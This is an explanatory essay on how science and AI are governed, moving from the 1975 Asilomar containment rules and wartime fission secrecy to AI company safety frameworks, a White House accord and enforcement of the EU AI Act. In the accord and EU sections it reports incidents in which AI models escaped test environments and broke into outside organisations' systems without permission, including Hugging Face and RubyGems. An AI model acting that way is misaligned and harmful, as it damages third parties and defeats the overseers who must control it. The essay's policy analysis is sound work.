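The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), by Berg and four other organisers, sets out a scheme for matching precautions to the estimated danger, with four levels of containment.

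| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Experiments whose hazards scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful, or harder to treat, than the original | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates a mist |
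| Moderate risk | Experiments that could well produce an agent able to cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves, filters, air pressure that draws air inwards, and host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High risk | Experiments whose product could be a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, and hosts that tests have shown to be confined to the laboratory |

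The weakened hosts were probably the most original part. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for them at the conference as a second barrier in case the physical one failed. For example, a scientist copying random pieces of mammal DNA would need a moderate-risk laboratory, as well as a host and carrier that could hardly grow outside the lab. The same experiment with frog DNA could use a low-risk laboratory with the safest host available.

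The statement asked scientists not to do some experiments at all with the methods of the time. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

The agreement was less harmonious than its reputation suggests. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident and suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might write their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote through the night and asked for a vote shortly before noon the next day. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen and Watson. Watson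 had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted it to end without such detailed restrictions.

### From a vote to official guidelines

The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976, and scientists who ignored them risked losing their grants. The guidelines did not directly cover companies, but other federal agencies used their own powers to make the few private laboratories in the field comply, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the guidelines.

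This makes Asilomar a mixed example of self-governance. Scientists proposed the moratorium, kept to it and wrote the first rules, but for most of the years that followed, a government agency that funded the research backed those rules. The guidelines were still soft law, but losing a grant can end a scientist's project, a much stronger penalty than a colleague's disapproval. AI companies have no equivalent funder, because they raise their money from investors and customers, who may prefer speed.

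The public took part only afterwards. Ann Arbor, Michigan, was the first American city to try to regulate the research, but the debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, became better known. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the Cambridge city council began to consider its own rules just as the NIH guidelines came out, and treated the research as a local public health matter. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none became law. In 1978 the government added members from outside science to the NIH committee. Fredrickson, then the NIH director, had reservations but later decided that the new members had helped to calm the dispute.

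The guidelines proved easy to correct. By January 1979 experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm, and the NIH relaxed the precautions for them. According to the National Library of Medicine, nobody has accidentally created a new epidemic germ in about three decades of research under the guidelines. That doesn't show that Asilomar prevented a disaster, because many of the dangers the scientists feared may never have existed. Fredrickson wants people to judge the conference by what its participants knew at the time, not by the lack of accidents or the later benefits of the research. By that standard it did well, because it let useful work continue, stopped the experiments that looked most dangerous and left room to tighten or loosen the rules.

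### What Asilomar left out

On the third day, the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists. The group asked them to continue the moratorium until the public could take part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

The agenda was also narrow. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the conference excluded genetic intervention in humans and deliberate abuse of the research. Its subject was "the means, not the ends". This limit was convenient because scientists who disagreed about changing human genes could still agree on laboratory precautions such as airlocks and gloves.

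People judge the results of this approach very differently. Berg and Singer (1995), who helped organise the conference, described it in *The recombinant DNA controversy* as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. In an anniversary essay reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut argued that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has ended up creating distrust. The fights in Cambridge and Congress give his argument some support, although the conference can't be blamed for every later dispute about genetics.

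Emery-Xu and colleagues count gene-edited babies among the misuses that Asilomar failed to prevent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, although scientists widely believed that nobody should attempt this yet. Blaming Asilomar seems wrong, because the 1975 conference set no rule on human embryos. But the case shows how weak peer pressure is against someone who works in secret and expects fame to outweigh disapproval. Punishment eventually came from the state, when a Chinese court sent him to prison.

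Cheaper tools have made this problem worse. In Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), one interviewee finds it hard to imagine a repeat of Asilomar now that so many people can alter genetic material, and has come to believe that researchers should not decide such questions alone. The anniversary meeting's organisers invited roughly 300 people, including many young researchers. The meeting led to 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

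### Keeping a discovery secret

Besides setting rules for how they do experiments, as they did at Asilomar, scientists have adopted norms about what they publish. The best-known example comes from the early history of the atomic bomb.

Leó Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. After German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. He nearly succeeded, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). By April 1939, several American laboratories had agreed and leading British physicists had promised their support. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so that scientists could keep a discovery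 secret without losing credit for it.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, but his team also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and they feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke it. Their reasoning was much like that in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The team published its measurements that month, and the other physicists gave up on the pact. The French results prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

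A second attempt worked better. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, now known as plutonium, that could also sustain a chain reaction. Szilard asked him to delay publication, implying with some exaggeration that an official secrecy effort was already under way, and Turner agreed.

Plutonium mattered because it offered a cheaper way to make a bomb. Engineers can separate it from uranium by ordinary chemistry. The alternative was to separate a rare form of uranium from the common form, which is chemically identical. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that this separation took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

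The secret nearly came out anyway in June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they had not seen its connection to nuclear fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist, set up a committee to review fission papers before American journals printed them. The government took no part. The physicists also kept quiet about a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists later wrongly concluded that it would not, and spent the war trying to obtain enough of a much rarer material.

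The main change since 1939 was the war. Scientists in France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on fission soon after it began, so the Americans no longer had to worry that Joliot's team would publish first. By June 1940 Germany was overrunning France, and even physicists who disliked secrecy accepted it. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Other conditions had been favourable all along. Nearly all important physics papers in the United States went through one journal, the *Physical Review*, whose editor had already helped in 1939, and both plans protected the authors' credit for their discoveries. Szilard had even proposed extra pay for young physicists who could not build a reputation while their work was secret, because he understood that people keep a norm more easily when they lose less by it.

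A current case is the call to stop work towards mirror bacteria. The molecules of life have a consistent handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be made of their mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such an organism, which could then spread with little resistance. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards a mirror cell themselves, asked researchers not to try to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for such work. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

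This goes further than a publication norm, since the aim is for nobody to build the organism. The scientists also published a long technical report on the danger, whereas Szilard had tried to keep his findings secret. They could probably be this open because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. The long timeline also makes restraint easier, since no laboratory is about to make a fortune from one or use it to win a war.

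### AI principles without containment

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to the Asilomar conference centre, where they produced 23 principles that thousands of people later endorsed. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the 2017 meeting achieved less than the 1975 one because it adopted no concrete measures to contain risk. A biologist could look up an experiment in the 1975 statement and find out what kind of laboratory it needed. An AI company could not learn from the 2017 principles which tests to run, what result would be alarming or what to do then. The principles also came with no moratorium, and no funding agency was ready to make them conditions for grants. Their vagueness is probably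 part of the reason so many people signed them.

More specific norms have had some effect in AI. NeurIPS, a leading research conference, began to require authors to discuss the wider impact of their work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that could have improved the targeting of drone strikes. Google then let the project lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed this promise from its principles in February 2025. Company leaders cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

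AI companies also sometimes hold back finished products, much as physicists once held back papers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared to be good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to a small group of partners such as banks and large technology companies. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. A company can restrict its own model indefinitely, but the restriction helps only until competitors build something similar.

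### How company safety frameworks work

Frontier safety frameworks are AI's closest equivalent to the containment levels of 1975. Each is a company's written policy on what it will do as its most advanced models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

A framework names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests its models during development and before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to apply stronger safeguards. Some safeguards make misuse harder, for instance by blocking requests about dangerous pathogens. Others protect the model's parameters from theft, since a stolen copy would run without the company's restrictions.

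Anthropic took the idea of "AI Safety Levels" from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It first applied its third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels".

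These policies are much more concrete than the 2017 principles. But unlike the rules of 1975, they let each company write its own thresholds, run or commission its own tests and decide whether it has passed. The companies also disagree about which dangers to cover. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through its other policies, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later.

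### The clauses about rivals

All three companies have reserved some freedom to do less if their competitors do less. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework states more generally that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, but required it then to acknowledge the level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

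There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, a second company may prevent little harm by protecting its own and may lose customers to the careless one. But the clauses also let the least careful leading company influence the standards of all the others, and a company that wants to relax its rules decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because it at least lets outsiders dispute that decision.

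Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the central promise of the first, which was not to train or release more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts more weight on regular public reports about risk. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that the political climate had turned away from regulation and that no company could achieve some safeguards alone.

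This is the reasoning of a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it may well be correct for a single company. It is also strong evidence of the limits of self-governance, since it comes from the company that had done most to promote such promises. Anthropic would have given up little by keeping its original pledge while its models stayed below the dangerous thresholds. Keeping it meant giving up much more once the models approached those thresholds, which was when the public would have needed the pledge. Some governments have since made parts of company frameworks legally binding, which changes that calculation.

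### Voluntary testing for the US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which AI developers can let the federal government examine their most advanced models for national security risks before release. The examination can take up to 30 days. Companies choose whether to take part, so this too is soft law.

The fear of losing a race that weakened the company frameworks also affected this order. O'Brien reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version on 21 May because he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead. A draft of that version allowed 90 days for the review, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, which also quotes an adviser who attributes the delay to industry objections. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial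 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the policy as a partnership with innovators, whom the government should not "stifle".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. A company has several reasons to volunteer, including early warning of flaws and good relations with a powerful customer. Government testers may also know about threats that a company cannot research itself because the information is secret. The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models and described the process as a way for companies to share models with advanced cyber abilities.

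Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried about how much discretion it gave the director of the National Security Agency, who leads the selection of models for review. The government could use that discretion against a company it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. Informal arrangements in general share this weakness, because a company that can refuse without a legal penalty may still fear government retaliation in some other matter, and vague criteria make that pressure hard to challenge. A developer with something to hide can also decline to take part.

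### The White House accord

The companies made a broader promise on 29 September 2026, when they and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for Trump's preferred term for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA. Trump published the two-page text on his social media platform.

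The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from breaking into other systems.
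2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

The arrangement is sensible because the people who run a control should not be the only ones to judge it. The clause about breaking into other systems responded to real events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. When companies admit such failures, others can learn from them, which is one of the better arguments for trusting the industry with some of its own oversight.

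The accord is weak on enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although its text allows that governments might later turn its measures into law. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies can apparently also choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The public could therefore be unable to tell whether a signatory has carried out all four layers or almost none of them.

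An auditor who is hired by the company and reports only to it is useful to a board that wants to know the truth, but gives little protection if the board has already decided to hurry. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop their AI systems, which is why Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

### When peer pressure is strong enough

Self-governance has some advantages, despite its record of broken promises. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions*, point out that treaties take years to negotiate and bind only the states that join them, while private bodies can write and revise technical standards more quickly. Companies often adopt these standards without being legally required to, because customers and trading partners expect it. By November 2021, one international committee had finished nine standards for AI. Johnson and Bowman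 also note that the process can lack transparency and that some bodies charge fees that keep poorer groups out.

In some areas, private groups are also the only ones working on governance. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science has proposed screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous germ by post. In 2022, the people behind it noted that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research.

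Competition can even encourage caution, because a developer can win business customers by making AI systems that are less likely than its rivals' to leak data or break into a supplier's network. Zuckerberg said that the companies had made the September accord to assure Americans that their technology was trustworthy. This incentive works best for faults that customers can see and that hurt them directly. Customers have less reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and they usually cannot tell which company offers more protection. When competition over AI intensified, Microsoft and Google both dismissed members of their AI ethics teams.

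Emery-Xu and colleagues reduce the matter to two conditions. People in the field must agree on what they are trying to achieve, and the threat of disapproval must not be overshadowed by other motives such as profit or national security. A little arithmetic makes the second condition clearer. Suppose that a company gains g by breaking a norm, that others notice with probability p, and that their disapproval then costs the company c. Breaking the norm does not pay as long as

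p × c > g.

In the testing game from the previous section, a developer gained 2 by cutting corners while its rival tested fully. If others notice half of such cases, their disapproval must lower the developer's payoff by more than 4 to deter corner-cutting. That loss is larger than the 3 the developer would have earned by testing fully.

A molecular biologist who broke the field's norms in 1974 risked a large penalty, because colleagues controlled publication, jobs and grants, and stood to gain only a few months' head start. Violations were also hard to hide, since a scientist normally gains from an experiment only by publishing it. An AI company depends much less on the approval of other AI companies. It can profit from a model without revealing how it built or tested it, which makes violations harder to detect, and the possible gain may be a large share of a new industry. Disapproval also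 loses force once several companies have broken the same norm, because none of them can credibly criticise the others.

The value of c could rise. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company that loses their respect may lose them to a competitor, a risk Google faced in 2018. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect social networks to make such pressure easier to organise, but they doubt it would survive a serious conflict between countries. In May 1914 workers marched through Vienna calling for peace, bread and freedom, and on 1 August many of them marched there again, calling for the death of all Serbs.

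## What can a national law achieve when other countries do not match it?

Violations of a law can be easier to detect than violations of a professional norm, and the penalties can be heavier. A regulator that can demand internal documents or test a model directly will notice more than a competitor would, and its penalties hurt even a company that does not care what its peers think.

The European Union's AI Act sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for companies that break its rules on general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. If the regulator caught half of all violations and always imposed the maximum fine, it would deter that company from any violation worth less than €300 million.

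The regulator can also shut a model out of the European market. A company that earned a fifth of that turnover in Europe would have €4 billion a year at stake, so exclusion is probably the stronger threat. But it is harder to use, because European customers would lose access to the model.

A national law is weaker when it may not apply to developers abroad. In the testing game from the section on competition, a fine of 3 for cutting corners made full testing the better choice for both developers. Suppose the fine applies to developer A but not to developer B, which is based abroad. A still tests fully and B cuts corners, so A gets 0 and B gets 5, whereas each would get 1 without any law. A's country has made its own company safer but let its rival win. If B needs customers in A's country, however, the regulator can fine B too, so both test fully and get 3 each.

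Emery-Xu and colleagues think mismatched rules matter little for many harms from the use of AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, most of the harm falls on Americans. A mismatch is more dangerous when the harm crosses borders or when the country with weaker rules gains power over the other.

### How officials align their rules

Governments can reduce the mismatch between their laws without a treaty. Regulators in different countries often know each other, face the same technical problems and can agree on a standard that each enforces at home. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a transgovernmental approach, in which mid-level officials, rather than national politicians, do most of the work.

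Bank capital is the standard example. Capital is mostly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Holding more of it makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so a country with strict rules may put its own banks at a disadvantage. In 1988 central bankers and supervisors from about a dozen rich countries, meeting in Basel, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed €8 million of capital for €100 million of ordinary business loans. Home mortgages counted at half weight, so the same amount of them required €4 million.

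The Basel agreement had no legal force until each country wrote it into its own rules. It worked partly because the United States and Britain had reached their own deal in 1987, and foreign banks did not want trouble in New York or London. But officials still watch what their rivals do. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the latest Basel rules by a year, to January 2027, to wait for clarity about American plans.

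AI might suit this method because only a few countries have leading developers. Those countries could align their rules first and let others join later, but countries without leading developers would then have little say in rules that affect them. A more basic problem is that the governments of the United States and China may each see the other's lead in AI as the greater danger, whereas bank supervisors in friendly countries all fear the same financial crisis.

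### When jurisdictions compete by loosening rules

An American company can register in any state, wherever its offices and customers are, and that state's law governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders. Registration brings in fees and taxes, so a small state has a reason to offer rules that managers like. About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered in Delaware. In 1974 the law professor William Cary called this competition a race to the bottom, and scholars now use "Delaware effect" for the loosening of rules to attract business.

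Delaware still faces pressure from other states that compete for company registrations. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package in January 2024, Tesla moved its registration to Texas. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a company's controlling owner.

It is less clear that the competition has made shareholders poorer. Investors can pay less for shares in companies with bad rules, which gives managers a reason to choose good rules. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) compared the market values of companies registered in Delaware and elsewhere. Small Delaware companies were worth more from 1991 to 1996 but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no difference in any year from 1991 to 2002. This is somewhat reassuring about company law but not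 about AI safety, because the victims of an AI accident will mostly be people who had no chance to demand a lower price in return for the risk.

Taxes provide stronger evidence of a race. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. When the other countries' average rate fell by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. The paper attributes almost all of the fall in rates to countries removing controls on moving capital abroad, which made it easier for companies to leave.

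The Delaware effect is therefore likely when a company can move cheaply and keep its customers, and when the place that attracts it gains revenue while the harm falls mostly elsewhere. An AI developer only partly meets these conditions. It can build its next data centre in another country, but it still needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, and few places have enough of all three.

### When strict rules spread

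Rules can also converge on the stricter standard. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law lets California seek permission to set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and other states can copy them, as more than a dozen have. Carmakers did not want to lose California's drivers, and once they had designed a cleaner car for that market, they had less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere. Sometimes they had a reason to support it, since it would burden competitors who had not yet made the change.

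Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described the European version in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world if five conditions hold:

- Its market is too large for companies to give up.
- It has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses stricter rules than other places do.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
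- Companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market.

A company may then follow European rules worldwide even if no other government requires it to. Foreign governments may also copy the rules, often with the support of companies that already follow them.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Christian Peukert and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 until six months after. The study found that websites substantially reduced their connections to outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, even when the law did not bind them. As an unwelcome side effect, Google lost less business than its smaller competitors and gained market share.

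Trade seems to spread strict standards in the same way. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, examined 108 countries over seven years and found that companies were more likely to adopt a voluntary environmental standard if companies in their country's main export markets had done so. This suggests that exporting to markets where companies have not adopted such a standard would not encourage exporters to adopt it.

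For AI, the condition about separate versions is the most doubtful. A company normally tests a model for dangerous abilities once, and it has to protect one set of parameters from theft wherever its customers live, so those precautions are hard to confine to Europe. But labels, privacy settings and refusals to answer certain questions are easy to vary by country, and a company can also leave a market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its open-weight models from Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

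The AI Act's influence on other governments is also uncertain. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) lists laws in South Korea and Vietnam and proposals in Canada and Brazil that, like the AI Act, regulate AI as a product safety issue. The resemblance is consistent with a Brussels effect, but countries with similar worries may also arrive at similar laws independently. A large enough trading partner can also push back, as President Trump did in August 2025 when he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

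### Selling is easier to regulate than training

A law on sales can sometimes change how goods are produced in another jurisdiction. California eats about 13% of America's pork but raises very few pigs. Its voters banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very tight confinement, and in 2023 the Supreme Court let the law stand. Farmers in Iowa who want to sell pork in California now have to give their sows more room.

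The AI Act uses the same method for copyright. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU needs a policy for complying with European copyright law, even if it trained the model in Texas. A seller operates openly and has customers, revenue and usually an office within the regulator's reach.

Training is different because a developer can do it without entering the regulated market. The regulator cannot inspect a foreign data centre without the host government's consent, and nothing passes through customs. A developer that uses its best model only for its own research, or sells it only to its own government, would lose little by being excluded from the market. An open-weight model is difficult to exclude even after release, since Europeans can download copies from anywhere. For these reasons, some proposals, such as the one by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), would have countries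 jointly restrict trade with places that fail to enforce minimum standards.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies mainly to uses of AI. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and a larger class of "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. The law treats general-purpose models separately because one model can serve thousands of uses.

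Every provider of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-weight models can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach this threshold in about 29 days. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and having more than 10,000 registered business users is only one of the factors it weighs. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) gives the same computing threshold but describes the number of business users as a second trigger.

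Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. The risks they have to address include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

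Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories must write a safety framework like those that companies had adopted on their own. They must also say who is responsible for four tasks: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret these terms. The four tasks resemble the four layers of control in the White House accord of September 2026, but in the EU a public authority can ask for proof.

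These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

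The Commission may have too few staff to use its powers fully. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Member states, whose national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would act as their point of contact.

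### What the EU postponed

European companies have argued since before the Act passed that strict rules would stop them from catching up with American companies. Mistral, a French developer, made this argument in 2023 while lobbying for lighter rules on general-purpose models. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty large European companies asked for a two-year pause, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

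The EU gave them part of what they wanted in a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but most of these systems now have until December 2027. Those built into products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Providers of systems already on the market also got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

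The amendments left the main duties for general-purpose models in force. They also added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This looks more like a compromise than a collapse of standards, but it is still evidence that fear of foreign competition can weaken a law after it has passed, even in a market of about 450 million people.

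### Does the law cover a model that escapes during testing?

The first serious use of the new powers has exposed a gap in the Act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Break-ins by Anthropic's models at three outside organisations came to light soon afterwards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post.

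In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it wanted to know how companies prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) confirmed in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

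The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, considers this exemption decisive and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test environment as putting an agent into service (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). An anonymous Commission official replied that the Act does not apply to testing as such but becomes enforceable if an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

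The Act's text gives some support to both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real-world platform. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins. The Commission also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That argument is convincing for a model the company later sells, but less so for one it never releases.

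This second case matters because, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in was one the company used only for internal research. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act has a structural gap because its duties depend on placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, replies that companies cannot assume a model is exempt because they keep it in-house. The Act's preamble partly supports this view. It excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU.

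The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents raises a similar problem. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The Commission has also said that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a test in May in which its models escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

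On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the companies win the argument about testing, the EU will have strong powers over a model once it is on sale but weak ones before then, when its developer knows least about what it can do and when a race to develop better models largely takes place.

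### California and New York

Most leading American developers are based in California, so the state can regulate them both as local companies and as sellers. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027.

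| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same developers as in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, secure models, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
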